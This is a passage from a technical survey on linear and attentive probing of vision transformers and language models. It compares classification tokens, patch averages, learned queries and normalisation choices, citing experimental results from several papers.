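so the constant part only shifts the bias. If δ is small but varies with the class, the probe can still use it, though it needs larger weights, which regularisation discourages. The probe results agree with this, since the classification token did about as well as the average before the last several layers. Whether the network itself uses this early content is a separate matter, which probing alone cannot decide.

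They also trained transformers without the skip connections in one block. The representations before and after that block were no longer similar, and removing the skip connections from a middle block reduced accuracy by 4%. This confirms that skip connections carry much of the representation forward, although removing them also changes what the network learns.

### Classifying from a single last-layer patch

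In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) concluded nearly the opposite, that the last layer mixes the tokens so thoroughly that all of them contain roughly the same information, much like average pooling. They took a ViT-B/16 that classifies ImageNet photographs from its classification token with 84.20% accuracy. Without further training, they applied its classifier to each patch token of the last layer separately. The accuracy averaged 75.75% over the patches and reached 80.16% at the best patch position.

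They also tested when the classification token collects its information. In the first eleven layers, they let the patch tokens attend only to each other. Before the twelfth, they inserted a classification token computed without any image patches, so it was the same for every image. The network still classified 78.61% of the images correctly, so one layer is enough to gather most of what the classifier needs. Because the experiment removed the token's earlier content instead of measuring it, it does not show that the token is empty before the twelfth layer in the unmodified network.

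Ghiasi and colleagues say their patch result contradicts the finding by Raghu and colleagues that individual patch tokens classify poorly even in the late layers. The two teams used different models and tests, and several of the differences could affect the results.

The models learned different classes. Raghu and colleagues probed for ImageNet classes in a model that, by their default, had learned the roughly 18,000 classes of JFT-300M, while the classifier that Ghiasi and colleagues used had learned the ImageNet classes. Its accuracy suggests that it had first trained on a larger dataset. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report 83.97% for a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k (14 million images) and fine-tuned on ImageNet, but only 77.91% for one trained on ImageNet alone. During fine-tuning, a single linear layer takes the classification token as input, so training shapes the last block to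 make ImageNet's 1,000 classes linearly separable.

The classifiers were also trained on different amounts of data. Raghu and colleagues fit each new probe on only 10,000 images, which makes the probes less accurate than a classifier trained on the full dataset. The smaller training set can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of probe did well on late tokens from the model with average pooling. The patches in their model were also twice as wide, so each token covered four times the area.

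A more basic reason is that neither training loss determined what the final patch tokens should contain. In the last block, the query maps and the two-layer network affect the loss only through the classification token, but the same weights are also applied to the patch tokens. A patch token whose query resembles the classification token's will receive a similar summary of the image. Otherwise, or if the update is small compared with what the skip connection carries, the patch token will stay local. Either outcome leaves the loss unchanged, so two models can easily differ, and the findings may both be right about the models they came from.

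They are also less contradictory than they sound. A token of 768 numbers can encode both the class of the whole image and the content of its own patch. A classifier that reaches 75.75% from single patches shows that the class is present in most of them, but not that the local content has gone. Ghiasi and colleagues have separate evidence on whether the local content remains. They selected the patches on which a feature was active and blacked out a growing share of them. In every layer but the last, the number of active patches fell roughly in proportion, as expected if activity at a position depended mainly on the image at that position.

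A direct test would use the same model to train a new probe on each last-layer patch token and to measure each token's similarity to its own patch. Without this test on a given model, it is risky to assume that its final patch tokens are either local or global. The second-to-last block is a safer source of local features because the two papers agree that spatial information remains there.

### High-norm patch tokens and registers

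An average of patch tokens can also include a few that no longer represent their patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that large, thoroughly trained vision transformers produce a small number of patch tokens whose vectors have a much higher norm, or length, than the rest. These tokens tend to appear in uninformative areas such as a plain background. When the researchers classified images from a single randomly chosen token, high-norm tokens gave much higher accuracy than normal ones, but they had lost information about their own patches. The researchers think the network detects redundant patches and uses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image.

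The proposed remedy is to add learned tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch and can take over this role. They pass through every block, and the user discards them at the output. A later paper, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), suggests that retraining is unnecessary. It traced the high norms to a small set of neurons and moved the effect into registers added to an already trained model, with results comparable to those of models trained with registers.

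The effect of high-norm tokens on an average depends on how large their norms are. Suppose that four of 196 patch tokens have ten times the norm of the others. They are only 2% of the tokens but contribute 17% of the total norm (40 of 232 units). Their share in the average is larger still if the normal tokens point in different directions and partly cancel out. This may help when probing for a property of the whole image, since the high-norm tokens hold global information, but for a local property they mostly add noise.

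Averaging after a transformer's final normalisation layer reduces the problem, because the layer brings all tokens to a similar length. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) averages 256 patch tokens after this layer. Tokens taken from intermediate blocks haven't passed through it, so high-norm tokens affect their average more unless the experimenter normalises the tokens first.

Patch averages usually leave out the classification token and all registers, as Lowe and colleagues do. Including the classification token by mistake gives it a weight of only 1/197 in ViT-B/16, but a token with a large norm can still affect the average at that weight, and including it would make the two readouts harder to compare. There is less agreement on whether to remove high-norm patches as well. Removing them requires a threshold, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the 2%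 of each model's tokens with the largest norms. Every model has outliers by that definition, even one whose tokens all have nearly equal norms, so it is better to look at the distribution of norms first.

Discarding the registers is a convention too. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* also trains classifiers on the registers of DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, together with the patch average and, in one version, the classification token. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that processes several images of a scene at once, uses registers to exchange information between the images and keeps them for later tasks. A probe meant to test everything a layer encodes about an image can miss information if it leaves out the registers.

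### Current conventions and side-by-side results

Probes for whole-image labels still commonly use the classification token alone. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it for ImageNet and uses the patch tokens to label each part of an image. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* uses only the average of the patch tokens, with 50 training images per class. I-JEPA and CAPI, two recent self-supervised methods, have no classification token, so probes on them have to use the patch tokens.

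Other studies join the two vectors, as Gardès and colleagues do for their linear probe and *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* does under the protocol for DINOv3. If z is the classification token and p̄ the patch average, the joined probe computes

W₁z + W₂p̄ + b

where W₁ and W₂ are the two halves of its weight matrix. Setting either half to zero gives a probe on one vector alone. The joined probe has twice as many weights, 1.54 million instead of 768,000 for ViT-B/16 and 1,000 classes, so it can overfit more when training images are few. Its score also can't tell which vector the information came from.

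A fourth convention takes tokens from several blocks. Concatenating the classification tokens of the last four blocks of ViT-B/16 gives a vector of 3,072 numbers. Gardès and colleagues take the patch tokens of the last four blocks for an attentive probe, which learns how to weight them. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction* uses patch and classification tokens from four evenly spaced layers for some tasks that need a prediction at each position. Combining blocks suits a comparison of whole networks, where the aim is to get the best features out of each, but not the study of a particular layer, because the score depends on all four blocks.

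In one of the fullest comparisons of the two basic readouts, Lowe and colleagues trained separate probes on the classification token and on the patch average for 17 models that have both. Here are their results for ViT-B-sized models on ImageNet and on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of closely related species.

| Model | ImageNet, patch average | ImageNet, classification token | iNaturalist, patch average | iNaturalist, classification token |
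|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 66.1% | 67.2% | 37.4% | 43.3% |
| CrossMAE | 65.5% | 64.8% | 38.3% | 41.7% |
| data2vec 2.0 | 62.2% | 61.0% | 29.7% | 31.3% |
| Bootleg | 75.5% | 76.7% | 50.9% | 58.3% |
| Franca | 78.7% | 81.7% | 63.2% | 73.6% |
| DINOv2 | 82.2% | 83.7% | 71.4% | 80.4% |

The first four models learned by predicting hidden parts of images or their representations. Lowe and colleagues introduce Bootleg. On ImageNet, the classification token did better for 14 of the 17 models across all sizes, usually by one to three points. The gap was larger on iNaturalist, at nine points for DINOv2 and more than ten for Franca, possibly because species differ in small details that attention can pick out but an average over the whole image dilutes.

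The ranking changed on tasks that involve counting objects or estimating their position and orientation, mostly in synthetic images. The patch average scored higher than the classification token on these tasks for 13 of the 17 models, with one tie. DINOv2 scored 41.3% with the average and 37.2% with the classification token, and Franca scored 38.6% and 32.8%. This makes sense for models that learn to give the same classification token to different crops of an image. A crop can change the number and position of the objects, so the training loss discourages the classification token from encoding them, but the patch tokens can still retain that information.

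These comparisons are slightly flawed because Lowe and colleagues normalised the patch average over batches of images and the classification token over its own entries, so the probes differed in more than their input. A nine-point gap in accuracy probably still reflects a difference between the two inputs, but a one-point gap may not.

Small changes in training can also have a large effect on the comparison. Lowe and colleagues trained the small version of Bootleg with different ways of hiding patches. With their preferred method, the patch average scored 67.8% and the classification token 68.9%. With scattered masks based on filtered noise, the scores were 35.9% and 18.4%. Bootleg applies no loss directly to the classification token, but passes it to the network that makes the predictions. The usefulness of such a token seems to depend on how much it helps with that prediction.

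Their main results give only the higher of the two ImageNet scores for each model. That is fair for judging how good a model's features can be, because it avoids penalising a model for an unsuitable readout. Reporting both scores is more useful for judging what a layer encodes. If the classification token does much better than the averaged patch tokens, this suggests that the class information is concentrated in that token, while the reverse suggests that it has stayed in the patches.

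### Language models without a classification token

BERT has a classification token at the front of the text, and every token can attend to every other. Most current language models that generate text predict each token from the ones before it, so a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. A classification token at the front of the text would be useless to a probe in such a model, because it could attend only to itself and its representation at each layer would be the same for every text.

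Only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text. In "The film was not good", the vector for "not" can't depend on "good", and the vector for "film" can't depend on either word. A probe for the sentence's sentiment can use the last token's vector or the average of all the vectors. In a text of N tokens, the vector for token i depends on i tokens, so the vectors depend on (N + 1)/2 tokens on average, or about half the text. Averaging therefore mixes vectors that reflect most or all of the text with others that reflect only its opening words.

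A language model's usual training loss applies at every position, where the model predicts the next token, whereas a supervised vision transformer's loss doesn't apply directly to the patch tokens. The last token's vector in a language model is therefore trained to predict what comes next, which may require only some properties of the text. A property that a single early word reveals, such as the language of the text, can be easy to decode from an average of the token vectors. A property that depends on how the parts of the text fit together, such as whether an argument contradicts itself, is more likely to require a probe on the last token or others near the end.

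Averaging the token vectors can also reveal the length of the text. Many models place the same start token before every text. Its vector s is constant, so it contributes s/N to an average over N tokens, and a probe can use this to estimate length. If positive reviews in a dataset tend to be shorter than negative ones, the probe could score above chance on sentiment by detecting length. Leaving the start token out of the average removes this source of length information. Padding tokens, which bring texts in a batch to equal length, should be left out for the same reason.

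The last token's vector depends on how the text ends. If one text ends in "good" and another in a full stop, the probe receives the vectors for those two tokens, which in the early layers mostly reflect the tokens themselves. Adding the same final token to every text avoids this. That token's vector starts out identical for every text, apart from any information about its position, and picks up information about the text through attention, much as the classification token does with an image in a vision transformer.

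## Learned pooling, and telling missing information from discarded information

A classification token gathers information with attention weights that the network learned during training. An attentive probe keeps the network frozen and learns a vector, called a query, that scores each token. Tokens with higher scores count for more in the average passed to the linear classifier. Comparing this readout with a plain average helps show whether probe accuracy is low because the layer lacks the information or because the readout discarded it.

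### One query and several

Let h₁, …, h_N be the tokens of one layer, each d numbers long, and let q be a query of the same length. The probe computes

sᵢ = q · hᵢ

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

r = Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ

scores = Wr + b

Training adjusts q, W and b together using only the class labels, so the probe must learn which parts of the image to weight most without being given their locations. If q is zero, each weight is 1/N and r is the plain average.

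*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* proposes a version with several queries, called efficient probing. Query number j produces its own weights aᵢⱼ by the same softmax, and a learned matrix Vⱼ shortens the resulting average:

rⱼ = Vⱼ Σᵢ aᵢⱼ hᵢ

The classifier receives all the rⱼ joined end to end. With tokens of 768 numbers and the default of 32 queries, each query contributes 24 numbers. After training, different queries give the most weight to different parts of an object, such as a bird's beak, tail and feet.

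For 1,000 classes and tokens of this length, a linear probe has 769,000 parameters. A single query with a bias adds 769. Efficient probing with 32 queries has about 1.38 million parameters, and most of the increase comes from the matrices Vⱼ.

If all the queries are zero, the Vⱼ stack into one matrix V and the scores become WVh̄ + b, where h̄ is the average token. Since V is square, WV can equal any weight matrix that a linear probe could learn, so adding V to average pooling doesn't let the probe represent any new functions. Yet on MAE, adding V raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. This gain must come from differences in training, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting gaps of that size between probes.

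### Linear and efficient probing on ImageNet

The same benchmark compares the two kinds of probe on frozen models pre-trained in many ways. Its linear probes use the classification token if the model has one, and otherwise usually the average over all positions.

| Model | Pre-training | Linear probe | Efficient probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL | generating images by removing noise | 32.7% | 57.0% | 24.3 |
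| SimMIM ViT-B | masked image modelling | 51.5% | 65.1% | 13.6 |
| MAE ViT-B | masked image modelling | 67.7% | 75.6% | 7.9 |
| MAE ViT-L | masked image modelling | 76.0% | 79.3% | 3.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-L | matching images with text | 84.1% | 86.1% | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L | matching images with text | 82.3% | 83.4% | 1.1 |
| BYOL ResNet-50 | matching two views of an image | 74.3% | 75.1% | 0.8 |
| DINO ViT-B | self-distillation | 77.3% | 77.8% | 0.5 |
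| DINOv2 ViT-L | self-distillation and masked patches | 85.2% | 85.6% | 0.4 |

DiT, SimMIM and MAE gained the most. Their losses apply to individual patches, so the network does not learn during pre-training to select the patches that matter for the class. DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP have a loss on a global vector and learn much of this selection during pre-training, so a new query helps them little.

BYOL's loss reaches the last feature map through average pooling, as in a supervised ResNet, so it makes sense that learned pooling weights help little. But BYOL is the only convolutional network in the comparison, so this result is weak evidence about convolutional networks in general.

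Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond [cls]*, found that MAE's classification token, which has no loss of its own, spreads its attention almost evenly over the 196 patches, so it collects something close to a plain average. A probe with one learned query over the patches raised the accuracy of MAE ViT-B from 67.8% with the classification token to 71.6%. In a copy of the model fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, the classification token attended much more selectively and reached 80.0%, while the query over patches reached 79.1%, so the learned query had no advantage once the network had learned to select patches itself.

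The gains can be much larger when the classes differ in small details. On photographs of 200 bird species, the masked model CAPI scored 25.9% with averaged patch tokens and 79.7% with one learned query. On car models, the same change raised MAE's score from 31.8% to 58.8%. The averaged score alone would suggest that CAPI encodes very little about birds.

The choice of probe can also change which model looks better. MAE ViT-B trails BYOL by 6.6 points with a linear probe but leads it by 0.5 with efficient probing. The same change of probe moves CAPI from 0.8 points behind CLIP to 0.2 ahead. These leads are small, and MAE's transformer is several times the size of BYOL's ResNet-50, so comparing MAE with BYOL here is weak evidence about their training methods. The gains also depend on the baseline. *Attention, Please!* reports 81.5% for a linear probe on CAPI, but Przewięźlikowski and colleagues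 measured only 76.2% with the average of its patch tokens.

The queries seem to work by locating the object. Replacing a query's weights with uniform ones reduced accuracy most for the queries that had put the most weight inside the object's bounding box.

Efficient probing raises accuracy over linear probing more in the middle layers than in the last one. At layer 6 of MAE ViT-B, the linear probe scored 45.8% and the efficient probe 69.6%. At layer 12, they scored 67.7% and 75.6%. The linear probe improved by 22 points over these six layers and the efficient probe by only 6, so much of the linear probe's improvement probably depends on the readout, as it may have with i-RevNet.

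### Reading tokens in a learned order

A probe can also learn an order for the tokens. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, introduced SSM-Probe, which scores each token with a linear function and sorts the tokens by score. The sorting is approximate so that gradients can pass through it. A linear recurrence then goes through the sorted list, updating a running state at each token, and a linear classifier reads the final output. Written out in full, this amounts to

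scores = Σₖ αₖ h₍ₖ₎ + b

where h₍ₖ₎ is the token in place k and αₖ is a matrix of weights that depends only on k. The image affects the weight of a token only by changing its place in the order.

Wang and Zhang trained several probes on MAE for five epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training set:

| Readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classification token | 56.7% |
| Average of patch tokens | 58.1% |
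| Recurrence, new random order for every image | 64.0% |
| One learned query | 67.7% |
| Recurrence, learned order | 70.3% |

The random order shouldn't beat average pooling. Averaged over all possible orders, its scores are (Σₖ αₖ)h̄ + b, which is a linear probe on the average token. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so that linear probe would have a loss at least as low. The six-point gap therefore probably means that five epochs were too few to train the average-pooling probe properly. The same readout reached 66.7% in the 90-epoch benchmark above, which supports this explanation. The learned order's lead of 6.4 points over the random order is a fairer measure of what it adds. Its lead of 2.6 points over the single query is harder to interpret, since the two probes may also have trained at different speeds.

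In a separate set of runs, scrambling the tokens after the probe had sorted them cut accuracy from 71.2% to 34.7%. This confirms that the recurrence relies on the order of the tokens. But the probe created that order, so the result is not evidence that MAE stores its tokens in any sequence.

A learned readout of patch tokens can still do worse than the classification token. On the bird photographs, DINOv2 scored 68.6% with the average, 82.3% with the learned order and 89.5% with its classification token. A test for missing information should therefore include the classification token among its readouts.

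### A small object among many others

The strongest evidence that pooling can hide information comes from tasks where the label depends on one small object. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) drew colored shapes on a white background. Each image has one target, a circle or an upright triangle in red, yellow or purple, which makes six classes. It also has 10 to 50 other objects. Some of these have a target shape and some have a target color, but only the target has both.

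They froze SigLIP, which turns each image into 729 patch tokens, and compared four readouts:

- the summary vector that SigLIP normally outputs for an image
- the average of the patch tokens
- a weighted average with one learned query, which they call a foveated readout after the fovea, the small area of sharpest vision in the eye
- an oracle, which averages only the tokens that overlap the target and so has to be told where the target is.

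The main test uses pairs of images. In the second image, the target's color, shape or both are swapped with those of other objects, so the label changes but the image contains the same colors and shapes as the first. The probe scores a point only if it classifies both images correctly. Random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 36, or 2.8%.

Their main probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so they were not linear even with average pooling. The appendix repeats the tests with linear classifiers. The table gives the paired accuracy for both, along with a test on photographs discussed below.

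| Readout | Shapes, small network | Shapes, linear | Photographs, small network | Photographs, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | – | – | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Summary vector | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| Average | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Learned query | 93.5% | 94.1% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Oracle | 99.3% | 99.3% | 33.0% | 31.5% |
| Random guessing | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

On the shapes, adding a hidden layer to the classifier made almost no difference. A linear classifier could decode the target's color and shape from the right tokens, but neither kind of classifier could decode them from a global vector.

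The global readouts did better on single images than guessing, which gives 16.7%. With a linear classifier, the average reached 62.8% with 10 to 19 distractors and 40.4% with 40 or more. It apparently used the overall mix of shapes and colors. Its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 61.8% as the number of distractors with the target's shape went from one to three, and fell from 60.9% to 39.6% as the number with the other target shape went from one to three. A probe that relies on the overall mix gives the same answer to both images in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong.

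### How averaging dilutes a local change

Michalkiewicz and colleagues explain the failure with a short derivation. Suppose that editing the target changes M of the N tokens and leaves the rest almost unchanged. Let Δhᵢ be the change in token i and Δ the average change over the M affected tokens. The average of all the tokens then changes by

(1/N) Σᵢ Δhᵢ ≈ (M/N) Δ

The target is about 28 pixels wide and each patch is 14 pixels wide, so a target aligned with the patch grid covers 4 of the 729 tokens. The average then moves by 4/729, or 0.55%, of the change in those tokens. With a learned query, that fraction is the total weight on the target's tokens. If that weight is 90%, the change that reaches the classifier is 164 times larger than with averaging.

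But dilution alone can't explain the failure. A linear probe can undo a constant factor of 4/729 by making its weights 182 times larger. When the target appeared alone in test images, the linear probe on SigLIP's average was right 99.8% of the time, although the target covered the same small share of the tokens.

The difference in a crowded image is that the other objects move the average too. Say that redrawing one irrelevant object shifts the average by about (M/N)s in a random direction, and that editing the target shifts it by (M/N)t. Redrawing K such objects independently produces a variance of about K(M/N)²s². Dividing this by the squared shift from the target gives

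K(M/N)²s² / (M/N)²t² = Ks²/t²

The factor M/N cancels, and the ratio grows with the number of other objects. Michalkiewicz and colleagues measured a similar ratio after standardising the features. With average pooling, the ratio rose from 7.0 in the least crowded images to 15.4 in the most crowded, while the number of distractors roughly tripled. With the learned query, it stayed near 0.3 because the query gives the other objects little weight.

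The swaps in the paired test make it even harder, because if the target turns from red to yellow and another object turns from yellow to red, the two changes largely cancel in the average. A second task lends some support to this explanation. All its objects are black, and only the target's shape changes between the two images, so no other change can cancel it. Linear probes on the average classified 52.3% of these pairs correctly, against 25% for guessing, even though the target was about half as large and covered fewer tokens. The learned query scored 94.2%. However, the second task is also easier in other ways, since it has only two classes and no distractors that share the target's shape.

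### The weaker result on photographs

The test on photographs asks two questions about the same image, such as what color the upper animal is and what color the lower animal is. The two objects belong to the same category but have different colors, and the probe must answer both questions correctly. A frozen text network turns each question into a vector, and a learned matrix turns that vector into the query, so each question can select different patches. The query put most of its weight on about five of the 729 patches.

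The learned query reached 17.0%, about four times the score of the global readouts but only half that of the oracle. Some of the remaining errors probably come from the data, since many objects have several colors and the human annotations are noisy.

The linear results for the global readouts are less informative than they look. The classifier receives the image vector r joined to the question vector t, so its scores are W₁r + W₂t + b. Both questions share r, so the difference between their scores depends only on the questions. The probe therefore cannot use a question to select between two objects, whatever the image vector contains. A network with a hidden layer doesn't have this restriction, so its 4.3% is better evidence that the averaged tokens make the information hard to recover.

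The descriptions of the oracle also conflict. According to the main text, it averages the frozen tokens inside the object's bounding box, but according to the appendix, its input was a crop of the box stretched to the full size of the image. If the appendix is correct, the network processed an enlarged object without its surroundings, and the 33.0% does not measure what the tokens of the original photograph contain. This doesn't affect the comparison between the global readouts and the learned query.

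### Comparing readouts before concluding that information is missing

Michalkiewicz and colleagues recommend trying a readout that can select tokens before attributing a failure on a local task to the network. In practice, this means training three probes on the same layer, with the same images and kind of classifier: one on a global vector, one with a learned query, and one with an oracle that averages the tokens at the known location. For a transformer, the global probe should be the better of the classification token and the patch average. For a convolutional network, feature-map positions replace the tokens.

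| Global | Learned query | Oracle | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | any | any | The information survives pooling. |
| low | high | high | Pooling discarded the information or made it hard to use. |
| low | low | high | The information is at the marked location, but the query did not find it. |
| low | high | low | The information is in tokens outside the marked region. |
| low | low | low | The layer may lack the information, or hold it in a form that these probes cannot read. |

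In a transformer, the query can score high while the oracle scores low, because attention can move information about an object into tokens elsewhere in the image. High-norm patch tokens are an example. A property of the whole image, such as the type of scene, may have no region to mark, in which case only the global and learned readouts apply.

Three low scores are much better evidence that the information is absent than one low score from a plain average, but they don't prove it. The property might depend on a relation between two distant objects, which a weighted average of tokens can lose just as a plain average does.

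High scores also need a baseline, which comes from running the same probes on the patch embeddings before the first block. An object's color, for example, is already in the pixels, so an oracle that can decode it from a late layer shows that the network kept the color but doesn't show that the network computed it.

### Whether an attentive probe still measures linear decodability

The main objection to attentive probes is that they aren't linear. Because the weights add up to 1, the equality for average pooling carries over to a probe with one query:

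Wr + b = Σᵢ aᵢ (Whᵢ + b)

This would be a linear function of the tokens if the weights aᵢ were fixed, but each weight depends on all the tokens through a softmax, so the probe multiplies one function of the tokens by another. It can compute things that no linear probe can, and a high score might reflect computation in the probe rather than in the layer. The training problem is also not convex, so two runs can give different results. Over five runs on the colored shapes with a linear classifier, the standard deviation was 1.5 points for the learned query and 0.1 for the oracle.

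The usual reply is that one query adds very few parameters. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues also point out that pooling only reweights the existing tokens and does not transform them, so they regard the gain as a measure of aggregation alone.

The benchmark partly supports this reply. An efficient probe with 48 queries and a shorter output vector scored 70.3% on MAE with just over 200,000 parameters, beating a linear probe with nearly four times as many parameters. More complex probes weren't reliably more accurate. Scoring the tokens with a three-layer network instead of a single query raised accuracy only from 71.7% to 72.8%, and a probe with a hidden layer after the attention step scored 74.1%, compared with 75.6% for efficient probing.

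But the number of parameters is a poor measure of what a probe can compute, as the colored shapes show. Suppose that one channel of each token is 1 for a target color and another is 1 for a target shape, and that both are otherwise 0. A query with a weight of 8 on each channel gives the target a score of 16, objects with only one of the two properties a score of 8, and everything else 0. If the target covers one token, 30 tokens have one of the properties and 698 have neither, the target's share of the weight is

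e¹⁶ / (e¹⁶ + 30e⁸ + 698) ≈ 99%

The softmax selects the one object with both properties, although no channel represents the combination. A linear probe on the average can't do this. The 94.1% in the experiment is therefore good evidence that the target's color and shape are both decodable from its tokens, but not that SigLIP has combined them into a single feature. The oracle doesn't settle this either, because it is given the target's location and so doesn't have to select the target.

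The argument from parameter counts is even weaker for the photographs. When CLIP is the frozen network, the matrix that turns a question into a query has 786,432 weights, 44 times as many as the linear classifier that follows it. The training set has only about 18,000 questions. Random-label checks are one way to test how much a probe of this size can learn on its own.

The form of its output limits a one-query probe more firmly. In the equation above, each class score is a weighted average of the scores that the same linear classifier gives to individual tokens, so it can never exceed the highest of them. The correct class can win only if, for every wrong class, there is at least one token where the correct class scores higher. Success therefore shows something about linear decodability from selected tokens, but not from the average of the whole layer. It seems reasonable to report it in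 those terms, next to the score of an ordinary linear probe.

This limit does not apply to every probe called attentive. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) describes one that scores tokens with a two-layer network but still gives the classifier a weighted average. Lowe and colleagues' main results use a probe with a nonlinear network between the attention step and the classifier, so the classifier's input need not be an average of tokens. On their tasks of counting objects and estimating position, DINOv2 ViT-B scored 58.3% with that probe, up from 41.3% with the patch average. On ImageNet, the probe gained only half a point over the classification token. The 17-point gain shows that the patch tokens contain much more spatial information than a linear probe can decode from their average. It is unclear how much of that information a linear classifier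 could decode from well-chosen tokens, because the score combines the effect of selecting tokens with that of the nonlinear network.

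## Fitting the probe and checking its score against baselines

Two researchers who probe the same layer with the same readout can get different accuracies if they scale the features, regularise the weights or choose the settings differently. An accuracy is also hard to interpret without comparing it with results from the same kind of probe on raw pixels, on an untrained network and on arbitrary labels.

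### From stored activations to a test score

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Run each image through the frozen network once and store the vector that the readout produces.
2. Divide the images into a training, a validation and a test set.
3. Compute the normalisation from the training images and apply it to all three sets.
4. For each layer separately, fit probes with several strengths of regularisation on the training images, and keep the setting that does best on the validation images.
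5. Measure that probe's accuracy on the test images.
6. Repeat the fit with other random seeds and report the mean and the spread.

Storing the activations saves most of the computing, because the network is far larger than the probe. Wu and colleagues extracted features from all 1,281,167 ImageNet training images once and reused them for every pass and learning rate. For ViT-B/16, the classification tokens for that many images take up 3.9 gigabytes at four bytes per number. All 197 tokens from one layer take up 775 gigabytes, which is one reason attentive probes need more resources.

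The drawback is that every pass uses the same crop of each image. Lowe and colleagues wanted random crops, flips and color changes, so they ran each batch through the encoder once and trained probes with 25 different settings simultaneously on its output.

A random split can leave near-copies of the same scene in both the training and the test set. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used pictures from a driving simulator to probe six models that answer questions about images. For most tasks, they avoided this overlap by taking the training images from eight simulated towns, the validation images from a ninth and the test images from a tenth, so a probe couldn't score well by recognising a street.

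Many ImageNet studies don't use a separate test set. Wu and colleagues tried 33 learning rates for 60 epochs each and reported the best of the 1,980 accuracies on the same 50,000 images. Lowe and colleagues reported the best of their 25 settings in the same way. This slightly inflates the score. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error on 50,000 images is 0.2 percentage points. If the 1,980 probes made independent errors, the best would beat a typical one by about 0.7 points. The actual inflation should be smaller because probes from neighbouring epochs are nearly identical. It can still matter when two models differ by half a point, though not when they differ by nine.

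The same habit would be much worse on small test sets. Theodoridis and colleagues had 100 test images for each two-class task, which gives a standard error of up to five points, and they chose the learning rate on separate validation images. Lowe and colleagues were also stricter on a collection of 19 small tasks that includes the counting tasks. They compared settings by training on 800 images and validating on 200, refit the probe with the best setting on all 1,000, and then tested it on a separate set.

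Theodoridis and colleagues repeated each fit ten times and found an average standard deviation of two points. Since the fit is convex, runs from different starting weights should give nearly the same score, so this spread mostly reflects incomplete training. They computed separate confidence intervals for the error from having few test images, which the spread does not include. Drawing a new sample of training images for each repeat, rather than only changing the seed, would also show how much the score depends on the training sample.

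Tuning each layer separately takes time, and some researchers don't do it. *Elucidating the Role of Feature Normalization in IJEPA* (2025) uses one learning rate, 0.001, for the probes on every layer. If one layer's features are much larger than another's, that rate may suit only one of them, and part of the difference in accuracy will then come from the optimiser.

### Feature scale and normalisation

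Theodoridis and colleagues found that the variance of individual features differed substantially between layers. In a transformer, every block adds to the residual stream, so the stream's vectors often grow with depth. Scale also depends on the readout. An average over 196 patch tokens varies less between images than a single token does, because some of the variation cancels out. If the tokens varied independently, the average's standard deviation would be one-fourteenth of a single token's.

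Feature scale affects gradient descent because the loss curves more steeply along the weights of large features. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 0.1, the curvatures differ by a factor of about 10,000. With a learning rate small enough to keep the first weight stable, gradient descent then needs thousands of steps to fit the second. Regularisation also penalises the use of small features more, because they need larger weights to have the same effect on the output.

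The common remedy is to standardise each feature with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images. The probe then computes

W((h − μ)/σ) + b = (W/σ)h + (b − W(μ/σ))

where the divisions apply feature by feature. The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the raw features, so standardising does not change which classes a linear probe can separate. It does change which solution a regularised probe finds. A feature that hardly varies gets the same weight in the penalty as any other, which helps if the feature is informative and hurts if it is noise.

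Batch normalisation does nearly the same thing. It uses the current batch's mean and standard deviation during training and stored running averages afterwards, so the finished probe is linear in the features. Layer normalisation instead computes a mean and standard deviation over the entries of each image's vector, so each image has its own scaling factor and the probe no longer receives the vector's length.

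*LeVLJEPA* (2026) divides each classification token by its length, standardises every dimension and fits a linear probe without a bias. The division can change the predicted class because standardising subtracts the mean, which has the same effect as adding a bias. Without that subtraction, the division would scale all of an image's class scores by the same positive number, and the highest score would stay the highest.

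Discarding the length of each token may reduce accuracy in some networks. Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, compared VMamba, which scans the feature map in four directions, with MambaOut, a convolutional network of similar design. They divided each token of the last layer by its length and applied the network's own classifier to one token at a time. On average, VMamba's tokens gave the correct class 52.5% of the time and MambaOut's 31.5%, which Yu and Park call a substantial drop. They conclude that MambaOut stores much of its class information in the length of its tokens. But the classifier was never trained on unit-length tokens, so a new probe might recover some of the lost accuracy.

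No normalisation is best for every network, but a comparison between layers should use the same one throughout.

### Least squares and logistic regression

A probe can also use squared error instead of cross-entropy. Let X have one row per image and one column per feature. Let Y have one column per class, with +1 for the correct class and −1 for all others. Ridge regression then finds

W* = argmin ‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖² = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

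where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the regularisation. W has one column per class here. The solution follows from setting the derivative to zero, which leaves the linear system (XᵀX + λI)W = XᵀY. With 768 features, this means solving a system with a 768 × 768 matrix, which takes a computer well under a second.

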